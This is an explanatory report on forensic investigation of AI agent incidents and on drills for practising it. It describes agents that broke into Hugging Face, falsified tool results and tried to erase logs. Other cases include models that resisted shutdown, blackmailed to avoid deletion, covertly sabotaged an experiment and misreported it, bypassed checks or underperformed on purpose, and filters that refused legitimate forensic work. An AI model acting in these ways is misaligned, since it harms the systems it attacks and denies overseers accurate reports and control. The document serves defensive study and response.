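The result also depends on how thoroughly someone searches. When the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, they tried to trace 15 messages about the attack and identified who wrote three of them. A more detailed search by OpenAI identified who wrote six of the same 15. OpenAI then repeated the search with about 300 messages and identified who wrote 25% of them. It estimated the true figure at roughly 30% after allowing for matches it had missed. Investigators should therefore have a person check some of the failed searches before concluding that the evidence is missing.

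### Sorting the activity and reading it by hand

Agents often began messages on the board with a word that marked them as a question, a result or a request to wait, so text patterns could sort about 93% of the entries into six categories. It was much harder to find scripts that agents had set up to report on how their tests were scored. The patterns for these matched 351 messages, but the investigators expect that most were false alarms.

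To find behaviour that has no fixed wording, they ran 12 scans of the full set of transcripts. In each scan, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections and listed the passages that fitted a description, with an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5. Their figure of about 700 agents attacking Hugging Face came from this method. In another scan, they searched for agents that tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

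The overlap between the scans proved useful. One scan for agents communicating outside the main board missed a channel that used the descriptive fields of stored files, but a scan for agents deleting messages found it.

A model also sorted the messages into 56 kinds of project. It couldn't reliably distinguish attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so the investigators merged the two groups in their charts. This removed some detail but kept them from publishing a distinction that was partly guesswork.

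Finally, the investigators read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves. Analysis agents had picked out most of these passages, so the investigators also read some chosen at random. A reader who sees only the agents' selections can't tell what kinds of things the agents tend to overlook.

### How better data changed the drafts

The investigation was supposed to take two days. If it had ended then, the public would have received a much vaguer account.

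| Visit | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | First about 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 board entries, later about 200 more transcripts and the full board | A draft without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, now with approximate times, and more time with the full board | A much fuller draft, with a warning that most of the activity was probably missing |
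| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts found with the text pattern, some of them already in the first set | The published report, with the history of the agents' projects and the discovery of falsified results |

OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. This was a sensible place to start, but it favoured transcripts that matched what OpenAI already knew. The investigators received the full copy of the board late on the last day of their first visit, when they had almost no time to use it.

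The word "PHASEONE" appeared all over the board, and the investigators at first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to one that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. An account based only on the earlier evidence could have overlooked one of the main organisers.

An organisation investigating its own agents will face the same problem, because managers want answers in the first week. It can give them a draft and state in it how much of the activity the evidence covers and which conclusions could still change. It should also save its searches so that someone can repeat them when more records arrive. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to rerun all their early analyses on the full set, so they marked the passages that still relied on the smaller one.

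### Falsified results and missing stretches

The investigators did not notice until their third visit that some transcripts contained false tool results. An earlier scan for deception had missed them, and the investigators found the first examples while following up that scan's findings. They then ran a scan specifically for tampering, which led them to at least 96 affected transcripts, or about 7%.

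The falsified results were easy to recognise once someone looked. In one transcript, an agent ran a command that should have printed a certain word and then paused, but the record shows a different word and no pause. The agent's reasoning openly described the trick and expressed delight that it had worked. In another test, a command should have created a file, but no file appeared on the machine.

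The figure of 96 is a minimum. The scan missed several cases that the investigators knew of, including one by the agent that had started the board. The investigators also looked for subtler falsification and found none. They would have expected to see some intermediate attempts if agents had progressed to hiding their tracks completely. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that agents kept writing about their tampering. An agent that falsified a plausible result and didn't mention it in its reasoning might have escaped all of these checks.

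Most of the transcripts also lacked small stretches of activity. Some broke off early, and container resets had erased parts of others, along with the agent's own memory of them. One agent noted in its reasoning that it had evidently written messages it couldn't remember sending. Agents had discussed deliberately causing resets to erase evidence. The investigators saw no sign that any succeeded, but a successful reset would have removed much of the proof.

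The board might also have been altered. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents gained control of the machine that held it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try and fail to delete messages. They think it unlikely that any agents made important changes, but they had no transcripts from that last day.

The second log that Dai and colleagues tested exposed both invented and missing entries. Without such a log, an investigator can do a similar check with logs from the network or the services the agent used. She takes a random sample of tool calls that should appear in those logs, such as downloads or sign-ins, and looks for them there. Then she picks random connections from the logs and looks for the tool call behind each one. Wijk and colleagues could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but had no direct access to it, which limited how far they could do this themselves, but an organisation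 investigating its own systems doesn't have that limitation.

### Analysis agents that made mistakes

Wijk and colleagues left most of the searching to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often managed teams of other agents. They say they could not have done the investigation in the time available without this help, which is credible given the volume of text. They are also unusually frank about how badly the agents sometimes did the work.

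One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't highlight the most important findings. The investigators had too little time to make much use of the results of three of the 12 scans. They believe that a competent person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

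The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, a problem that was harder to notice. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and gave it a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

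That second opinion helped little if both agents shared the same bias. GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation, and about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on it. The investigators didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they doubt they would have caught it if it had. They also worried that reading about agents that helped one another might encourage it to do the same.

A model from a different developer would be a better second reader, since models sometimes favour their own output or that of similar models, as Dubois and colleagues warn. It should receive the original passages without the first model's verdict. People should then read the cases on which the two models disagree, because disagreement suggests that a case is unclear. People still need to label some of the cases on which the models agree. Planted transcripts with known misbehaviour can test analysis agents just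 as they test human reviewers.

A developer may not want to send its unreleased model's reasoning to a competitor, and a company may have promised its customers not to share their data. Both can avoid sharing this data by running an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) on their own machines. Hugging Face did this in July, though at first for a different reason.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

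Hugging Face first tried to analyse the break-in with leading models that it accessed over the internet. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, these were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and they blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the safety filters couldn't distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone preparing one. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware. This also kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, within the company's systems.

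Wijk and colleagues had the same difficulty at first, even on OpenAI's premises. They could continue because OpenAI gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its filters for hacking. Few victims of an attack could arrange such access quickly, so SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises organisations to test their chosen model on real malicious material before an incident, and to keep an open-weight model available. The test should include the organisation's own scanners, because an open-weight model that accepts the logs may still be worse at interpreting them.

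Hugging Face had a rough timeline within hours, but the full one, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, took until late July. Willison calls it extremely detailed. According to the report, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

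Most of the material came from logs that the agents had left in an outside sandbox they had taken over and used as a base. Hugging Face worked out which commands the agents had run there and matched them with its own platform's logs. If an agent ran a command to fetch a dataset, the platform should have logged a request for it at about the same time. The platform's logs provided the kind of independent check that the OpenAI transcripts needed.

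The daily totals, given by noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, show how uneven the attack was.

| Day | Reconstructed actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Exploring possible targets |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Moving through Hugging Face's servers and network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
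| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, keeping access and removing traces |

Activity on the agents' message board also peaked on 11 July and fell sharply after many agents stopped running early on 12 July. Hugging Face and Wijk et al. worked from largely different records, so their agreement on the course of the attack is stronger evidence than either timeline alone.

Hugging Face inferred from the actions it could see that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their test. But Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most were looking for clues about how the test was scored.

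## Establishing why the agent did it

OpenAI agrees with Hugging Face, and disagrees with Wijk and colleagues, about what the agents wanted in July. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as searching for solutions to the test. The right fix depends on the agents' motive. Keeping solutions out of reach would stop agents from copying them, but would do little about agents that want to fool the scorer.

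The same is true of smaller cases, since a clearer instruction or a simple block may be enough for a confused agent but not for one that knowingly broke a rule. Some fixes work only partly, as when OpenAI's rewritten instructions didn't end its coding agents' attempts to get round access errors. The old instructions were probably only one of the causes.

Model forensics means testing explanations of why a model took a particular action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes also using it to help determine whether the model is likely to do something worse later and whether the behaviour would persist in other settings. The aim is to clear the model of misalignment or build a case against it. Building a case is harder because managers have good reason to doubt a claim of misalignment and will want strong evidence before they pay for an expensive response.

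### One action, several motives

*Why did my model do that*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a test in which Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had to improve a company's pitch email to investors. A legal review in the company's files showed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding its concerns to the email.

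The model's reasoning suggested several motives, each of which would have produced much the same email. It might have objected to the surveillance, feared that silence was illegal, or wanted to protect the investors or the company. It might even have taken the legal review as an implicit instruction to disclose.

The researchers removed the possible motives one at a time. Removing the ethically troubling content cut the disclosure rate from 65% to 35%, about three times the drop from any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several motives together. The recipient also mattered. The model disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when writing to the board, 23% when writing to a regulator and 11% when writing to landlords. Ethical concern alone wouldn't explain that pattern, and the researchers think the recipient's financial stake played a part.

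Asking the model for its reasons would have given a misleading answer. It endorsed many motives at once, and ethics was not the one it cited most often.

There may also be no motive to find. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates systematic errors from errors that vary between attempts and serve no goal. An investigator can't tell from a single transcript which kind occurred. If the agent fails in a different way on each rerun, a hidden goal becomes a less likely explanation.

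### How to test an explanation

*Model Incrimination*, the research paper behind the warning-shot post, describes a method in which investigators read the agent's chain of thought for hypotheses, then test them by changing the agent's environment.

An investigator should begin by reading many runs by hand, including some in which the agent behaved well, and write down every explanation the agent's reasoning suggests, without yet treating that reasoning as proof. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, also look at what the model appeared to believe and what else it could have done.

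Each explanation should then yield a prediction, preferably one the others don't share. For the invented agent that skipped a commit check, the list might look like this.

| Possible explanation | Change to the task | Result to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent avoids effort | Leave fewer old errors in the project | It skips the check less often |
| The agent thinks old errors don't matter to the user | State that it must fix them first | It stops skipping the check |
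| The agent doesn't understand the skip option | Explain what the option does | It stops skipping the check |
| The agent knows the user would object | Let it choose how closely someone reviews its work | It chooses a lighter review after skipping the check |

The first test is better at separating the explanations. In the second, an agent that avoids effort might also obey a firm instruction, so the result is less decisive than it looks.

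The investigator changes only one feature and compares the rates of workarounds over many runs. Detecting a small difference takes a lot of runs. She needs roughly 325 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 13% to 6.5% at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 runs of each, she would expect two or three workarounds in one set and one or two in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

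It is worth checking early whether the agent's goals conflicted with someone else's or whether it faced a threat. *Propensity Inference* (2026) found that models took more unsanctioned actions in either situation, in line with earlier research.

Even a simple change can mislead an investigator, who might delete an instruction from the prompt but overlook a copy in a project file. Removing errors from a project also shortens the error messages, which could itself affect the agent. One cause can also mask another. In the whistleblowing study, moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect at first, but it lowered the whistleblowing rate after several stronger motives had been removed. An investigator who tested only one factor at a time would have wrongly concluded that the country did not matter.

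When a run is long, it helps to find the step at which the misbehaviour became likely. The investigator restarts the agent many times from the middle of the transcript and sees how often the misbehaviour follows. If it is already common from there, she repeats the test from the middle of the earlier half, and otherwise from the middle of the later half. In a run of 400 steps, about nine rounds can narrow the search to one step, provided a single step was decisive.

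The same technique works on individual sentences of reasoning. A reader's comment on *Why did my model do that* describes a case where DeepSeek R1 deceived its user, partly to stay consistent with earlier behaviour it took to be its own. Removing the sentences linking the model to that behaviour reduced the rate of deception from 46.9% to 33%. Those sentences evidently contributed, but most of the deception had some other cause.

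Last, the investigator checks whether the agent hid what it did, since an agent that does so probably knows that somebody would object. The investigator then writes down what the evidence supports and which observations still don't fit. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research* (2026) calls for shared levels of evidence in research on misalignment. An incident report can apply this idea by stating whether an explanation rests only on the agent's reasoning, on one test, or on several tests that don't share the same weakness. Investigators can't check the true motive directly, so agreement between independent tests is the best available standard.

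### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

The invented run is based on a real test of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025, according to CAISI. The check was a type checker, a program that looks for mismatched kinds of data in code. The model could either fix all the old errors or bypass the check against its instructions, and it bypassed the check in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks that the repairs would be a lot of work, and sometimes that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

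The researchers first tested whether the agent was taking the shortcut to avoid work. If so, it should take the shortcut less often as the number of errors fell. The rate declined smoothly, which is better evidence than a single drop because it follows the amount of work.

But a conscientious engineer might also fix old errors if there were five, and decide that several hundred were outside the assignment. The researchers therefore described the situation to the model in the third person and asked what the agent should do. If the model mistakenly believed that it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have recommended doing so, but it never did.

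The third-person answers in the commit test don't fully establish what the model believed while it was working, because a model can apparently judge an act correctly when asked about it in the third person and still defend it when the act is its own. According to the same reader's comment on *Why did my model do that*, Kimi K2 Thinking broke a rule in another test by reading a file that contained a secret number. When the researchers continued the run and asked the model about this, it called the act legitimate 80% of the time, but it never did so when they asked about the same act in the third person.

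Next, the researchers tested whether the model knew that the user would disapprove. They let it choose the scope of a review of its work. Only a broad review would reveal the shortcut. A model that was covering up should choose a narrow review more often after taking a shortcut than after fixing the errors properly, but the researchers saw no such difference. Tests like this need many runs. If the model takes a shortcut in 13% of runs, researchers need about 385 runs to get 50 with a shortcut.

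The missing cover-up could have other explanations. The model may have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice. It may also have known that the user would object but been unwilling to hide what it had done. The researchers conclude that the laziness is real and that they have no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they say they could easily be wrong about the second point.

A company with this agent could reasonably start by blocking the skip option and telling the agent what to do about old errors. If the agent then found another way round the check, the company would have reason to reconsider the charitable explanation.

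### Alarming behaviour with an innocent explanation

The warning-shot post collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more benign explanation. The evidence is better in some cases than in others.

In one of the better-supported cases, models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, despite instructions not to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. The behaviour, which had looked like self-preservation, disappeared once the instructions made clear that the shutdown came first. This is strong evidence of confusion, because a model trying to keep itself running would have had little reason to stop resisting after that clarification.

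In another case, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed a person in 86% of runs when it faced deletion. The rate fell to 18% when Hopman and colleagues removed one instruction, which told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. This is strong evidence that the instruction caused most of the blackmail in that test. It is much weaker evidence that the model was harmless, because the instruction didn't mention blackmail and removing it didn't eliminate the behaviour. Macar and colleagues found separately that the model's sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate. This is evidence against self-preservation as the motive, but it doesn't identify the real one.

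In a third case, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results after testers planted false and defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. Anthropic found that the model took the material for a prompt injection (text planted to hijack an agent), which it had been trained to ignore. This explanation is plausible, but the support for it is moderate because the post doesn't mention a test in which the model stopped inventing results once it no longer suspected an injection. The user would have received false results whether or not the explanation is right.

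The evidence is weakest in a second case involving Kimi K2 Thinking. The agent had to write a prompt that would make an older model better at maths, and it often cheated by copying answers to the practice questions into the prompt. It stopped when the test software made it write down after every turn whether it risked doing this. The researchers attribute the cheating to poor judgement, but an agent that knew it was cheating might also stop once it had to report on itself.

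The post's examples were chosen to show that benign explanations are common, so they can't show what proportion of alarming behaviour is benign. They are still a good reason to investigate before announcing misalignment.

A test can make it hard to blame an incident on an innocent misunderstanding. In one of the real incidents that Anthropic found in July, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the situation as a simulation, although it had clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, then ran the model again. The model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could analyse it.

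Lynch and colleagues describe a simulated case that is also difficult to excuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research agent, objected to its team's plan to remove certain concepts from a model in an experiment. It reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, so it secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that the job had run successfully. It admitted this only when asked directly. The model interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs of the simulation and openly in another eight.

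In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that the scenario might be a test. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much. Other researchers have found that Gemini models sometimes recognise which kind of misbehaviour a test is designed to detect and then deliberately produce it. The transcripts are strong evidence that Gemini knowingly concealed what it did in the simulation, but weaker evidence that it would do the same in a real laboratory.

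### What training had rewarded

The cause may also lie months before the incident. *FALC* (2026), a model of the AI life cycle for forensic investigators, advises them to look for evidence from every stage, not only the one in which the suspected offence occurred. OpenAI did this after the July attack, and its review of training found a cause that the July transcripts alone could not have shown.

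One training task asked an agent to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and give it a particular update time, but the site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser had root privileges, which meant full control of the machine. It used them to give itself root access, then changed the time. The agent received a reward for this in training, as had the agent that copied the hidden software library.

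Besides the growth in probing, OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to its research model. In one of those runs, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the messaging habit began with an official collaboration tool, from which models had learned that working together was beneficial. The research model had also trained while agents could use the first improvised message board.

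Someone who read only the July transcripts might add a firmer rule to the prompt and leave the faulty training tasks in place.

The rising rates and the rewarded examples are strong evidence that training contributed, but they don't show how much. The model also became more skilled during training, and a more skilled agent finds more weaknesses. Repeating the training without the faulty tasks would be a direct test, but it would be expensive, and OpenAI doesn't report having done it.

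The tasks also contributed. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more room to reason.

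A model's training doesn't determine its behaviour by itself, because its instructions and software can matter too. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same test. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the system prompt and harness that OpenAI uses in a public product. (The report names the product as ChatGPT in one place and Codex in another.) The prompt and the harness changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them made the difference.

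### When a replay is impossible or misleading

A replay requires the saved transcript and files, and an environment in which the agent can run again. Each investigation takes a lot of work, so a team can do only a few and should reserve them for the most suspicious cases. The organisation therefore also needs a monitor with few false alarms.

Live services are the hardest part to restore, and investigators can't let the agent attack another company's servers again to see whether it would repeat the behaviour. The warning-shot post suggests having a language model imitate the service's replies. Investigators can check the imitation by sending the model the agent's original requests and comparing its replies with the recorded ones.

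Even a good replay can't recover the exact decision. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites research that treats the randomness of models' decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstruction. If an agent misbehaves in 13% of reruns, investigators learn what it tends to do in that situation, but not what caused it to misbehave in the original run.

The agent may also realise that the replay is a test. This matters more if it guesses what the test measures and adjusts its behaviour than if it only notices that the setting looks artificial. In the whistleblowing study, Kimi K2.5 mentioned a possible test in fewer than 10% of runs, and behaved almost the same in those runs as in the others. But such counts miss any suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

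An agent's written reasoning is already an imperfect guide to why it acted, and it may also become harder to read. A comment in *faul_sname's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, describes words in a model's reasoning whose meaning shifts with the context and never quite matches ordinary English. This would hinder investigators more than monitors, because a monitor might still be able to answer a set question about such text, such as whether the agent is cheating, while an investigator needs readable reasoning to work out which questions to ask.

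An agent that misbehaves only when it has a good excuse would be the hardest to investigate. Investigators can conclude little about such an agent from failing to find a cover-up, unless they have first shown that their test catches a model known to cover things up.

### What a deployer can test

A company can do much of this without access to a model's internals. *Why did my model do that* used only black-box methods, which rely on what goes into a model and what comes out. *Model Incrimination* reports that reading the model's reasoning and changing its environment are highly effective. To use these methods, a company needs its own saved records, a safe copy of the tools the agent used, and a developer that still offers the same version of the model.

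Suppose a customer-service agent pays several refunds above the company's limit of £100. The company connects the agent to a fake payment system and replays each conversation 50 times. It then states the limit more clearly in the instructions and repeats the runs. If the excessive refunds stop, the company has a usable fix, even if it never learns exactly why they happened. If the agent instead starts dividing a £180 refund into two payments of £90, it has probably understood the limit and is working around it. A clearer instruction won't be enough, so the payment system needs to enforce a total for each customer.

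The company can also give the same task to a model from another developer. If both models overpay, the most likely cause is the instructions or the tools. If only one does, the model matters too. In the whistleblowing study, for example, DeepSeek V3.2 never blew the whistle in the situation where Kimi K2.5 often did.

Black-box tests are much less reliable against a model that hides what it can do. In an AI Security Institute exercise, investigators had to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Black-box methods were largely ineffective, and the more promising methods needed deeper access than outside evaluators often get. The models in the exercise showed their full abilities only when given a password, and a real model may hide its abilities differently. Still, a company that suspects concealment shouldn't rely on its own tests to clear the agent. It should restrict what the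 agent can do and send the developer the transcript, the files and the results of its reruns.

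## Practising on minor incidents and in drills

The refund agent in the last example may have cost its company a few hundred pounds, and an engineer could cap its payments in an afternoon. Replaying every conversation 50 times is easier to defend as practice for a case with much more at stake than as a response to a loss of that size.

### The argument for starting early

The case for such practice runs as follows:

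1. A serious incident leaves little time to learn.
2. The skills and tools for investigating one take months to build.
3. Minor incidents already happen often enough to practise on.
4. What people learn from minor incidents helps them in serious ones.
5. Organisations should therefore investigate some minor incidents now, in more depth than the harm they did would justify.

Serious incidents move fast. In July, the agents shared working credentials 29 minutes after their malicious upload to Hugging Face. How long preparation takes is less certain, but months is a reasonable guess. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of a serious case could take weeks or months, and that assumes competent investigators who have the records. A company that must first agree on a log format and get access to five teams' transcripts won't finish either job in the week of the incident.

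*If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends that researchers studying models' motives refine their methods through case studies of today's models, so that the methods are ready if safety comes to depend on them. It adds that this may not have been feasible a year earlier, because only recent models have motives, such as laziness or the pursuit of reward, that are robust enough to practise on. The law firm Bristows argues in *When the agent has already acted* that companies deploying agents have to design detection, suspension, reconstruction and notification in advance.

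The idea of learning from minor incidents is older than AI agents. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, a LessWrong post, passes on advice drawn from high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work with few accidents. These organisations track their failures, including small ones, and work out what they can learn from each.

METR (2026) applied much the same thinking to two security incidents of its own, though the intruders were outsiders rather than METR's AI agents. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either case, but it investigated both thoroughly with its security consultants and published an account of them.

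Whether lessons from minor incidents carry over to serious ones is the least certain part of the argument.

### Where practice cases come from

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases collected for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. In each case, an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR found 24 of them in public documents, mostly the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models. Another 18 came from METR's own tests, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

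In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone to some degree. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. This makes the cases suitable practice for new investigators.

The 44 cases show that organisations have material to practise on, but not how common misbehaviour is. METR chose the 18 cases from its own tests because they were the most interesting, and it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, and that number may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. METR also can't rule out that companies missed or withheld much worse incidents.

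Public accounts often contain too little detail for anything beyond a discussion. To practise searching its own records, a company needs cases from its own agents, and most companies that use agents heavily will have some. AI Investigations, a small independent website with playbooks and case files, describes three incidents from ordinary use and found no published formal investigation of any of them. In one, from February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails in bulk from the inbox of an alignment director at Meta, despite an instruction not to act and later orders to stop. The usual explanation, that the software lost the instruction when it condensed the agent's long history, comes from the person who ran the agent, and nobody else examined it. The deletion was minor compared with the July attack, but an investigator could have learned a good deal from it.

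Ready-made cases are also becoming available. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents as 108 offline replications, at a cost of $3.28 each. They pair a replication with a control that lacks only the supposed cause. One replication is based on a July 2025 case in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. The project's tests use the live database in the replication and a temporary one in the control. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the replication runs and in none of the 15 control runs. A trainee can study a transcript from the replication, name a cause and then use the control to check the answer.

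Investigators mostly learn to recognise mistakes from these replications. In 62 of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, there was no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, and in two cases the sources contradicted the record. According to a headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. Practice cases should therefore include some in which a person was responsible.

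*If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that investigators practise recognising misalignment on pairs of runs that show the same bad action with different reasons behind it. In its example, an agent is asked to repay a friend, jack.thompson, but sends the money to jack.thompsom. In one version, the agent has a hidden instruction to divert the payment. In the other, the agent makes an honest payment, and the researchers then change the spelling of the name throughout its record, so that it appears to have paid the address it was given. The investigator has to identify the agent that diverted the payment without seeing the hidden instruction. The post calls the example hacky, but a company could make such pairs from its own transcripts in a day.

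### What practice trains

Reading a procedure teaches people what they should do. Practice shows whether they can do it with the tools and permissions they have.

| Skill | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Knowing where records are and having access | The responder opens the right transcript without asking anyone for permission |
| Writing queries | The search finds the planted runs, and the responder can name the kinds of run it would miss |
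| Telling mistake from misalignment | The investigator writes down several explanations before testing any, and says which result would separate them |
| Escalating early | The responder calls the incident owner about what the agent did, before knowing why |
| Deciding under uncertainty | The owner pauses a run on incomplete evidence and notes what would change the decision |
| Working across teams | Security staff ask someone who understands the model to read the transcript within the first hour |
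| Finding gaps in the logs | The report distinguishes "we have no record of this" from "this did not happen" |

Staff probably need to practise early escalation the most. Someone who calls a colleague at night about something harmless feels foolish, and will wait longer next time unless the colleague thanks them. When a team at OpenAI first saw the message board in May, knowledge of it stayed within that team. Drills let staff practise making these calls when nothing is at stake, and let senior staff practise responding well.

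### Four kinds of exercise

The costs below are rough estimates for a team of six that already has a central log store.

| Exercise | Staff time | Trains best | Leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of a real minor case | 5–10 working days, spread over a few weeks | Reconstruction, testing of motives, finding gaps in the logs | Speed, decisions under pressure |
| Discussion exercise | About 2 days, including preparation | Escalation, authority to decide, work across teams | Whether the tools and permissions work |
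| Planted incident that responders do not know about | 4–6 days, including preparation and interrupted work | Noticing, escalating and pausing at an inconvenient hour | Deeper analysis of causes |
| Timed log search | Half a day | Access, queries, knowledge of the records | Judgement about what the results mean |

The timed search should come first, because it takes the least work, half a day in all, and the other exercises are of little use if nobody can find a transcript. An organiser picks a question with a known answer, such as which agents contacted a certain address last month, and gives two people an hour to answer it. The person who built the log store should sit out, because the organisation needs to know whether anyone else can search it.

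In a discussion exercise, people say what they would do as the organiser reveals new facts. This is good for settling who may stop a release, but it doesn't test whether people can do what they say, such as pull the network logs in ten minutes. The organiser should write down such claims and test a few of them the same week.

A full review applies every step in the preceding sections to a real case, from preserving the files to testing explanations. It is the only one of the four exercises that uses real evidence, including any gaps in the organisation's records.

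A planted incident is the most realistic kind of drill and the riskiest. The organiser should tell a few people in advance, including someone who can end the exercise at once, and keep the planted agent away from customers and outside systems. Responders have to treat every alert as real until the organiser confirms that it is a drill. Otherwise they may dismiss the next real alert as an exercise. Claude Mythos 5 made a similar mistake when it took the real internet for a simulation.

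Organisations that already run security exercises can adapt them. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that have slipped out of control, recommends adding scenarios with autonomous agents to existing red-team exercises, in which one group plays the attacker. It also argues that one joint exercise between several kinds of specialist and a company that deploys agents would teach more than further theory about how such teams should work.

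A small company might run a timed search every month, a discussion exercise and a full review every quarter, and a planted incident once a year. An AI laboratory that tests agents with reduced safeguards should plant incidents more often, some of them at weekends.

### A drill in full

This drill takes three hours, followed by a 45-minute review. It needs an incident owner, an on-call responder, a security engineer and somebody who knows how the company configures its agents. Everything happens in an isolated copy of the company's systems, with invented customers.

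The drill opens with a message from the support team. About 1,800 customer records have disappeared from the live database since Friday, and a maintenance agent is still running. The organiser has hidden the relevant runs among 3,000 ordinary ones. The team doesn't know that the database's own log contains seven deletions:

- Four came from agents that ran the project's tests, which somebody had connected to the live database by mistake.
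- One came from an agent with a hidden instruction to delete records and to say that it had only run the tests.
- One came from an agent whose transcript the organiser has removed from the log store.
- One came from an engineer who used the agents' shared account by hand.

The time limits run from the opening message.

| Time limit | Question | Pass mark | Faults that a failure exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
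| 10 minutes | Who owns the incident, and how severe is it? | One named owner and a severity level, both in the decision log | An outdated rota, or severity rules that nobody can apply |
| 15 minutes | Can you stop the running agent without losing evidence? | The agent is suspended, and the team has saved its transcript and the state of its machine | Only an absent engineer can pause agents, or the only stop button also wipes the machine |
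| 60 minutes | Who or what deleted the records? | All seven deletions found, and five matched to transcripts | No run identifiers in the database log, or no access to it |
| 75 minutes | What can the records not tell you? | The missing transcript reported as a gap, and no agent blamed for the engineer's deletion | Unnoticed holes in the log store, or shared accounts |
| 90 minutes | What do you tell managers? | Half a page that separates facts from guesses, checked by a lawyer | Nobody knows whom to call about lost personal data |
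| 150 minutes | Why did the agents do it? | At least two explanations, a test to separate them, and the dishonest run singled out | No one on the team can read a transcript critically |
| 180 minutes | Can the agents restart? | Not until the tests no longer reach the live database and someone has examined the dishonest run | The people who want the agents back decide |

The transcripts of the four mistaken agents contain only a command that runs the tests, with no mention of deleting anything. A team that starts by searching the transcripts for deletions will find only the agent with the hidden instruction, and may tell managers that a single rogue agent destroyed all the records. The database log shows all seven deletions, so a team that starts there will find them all and then look for the runs that caused them.

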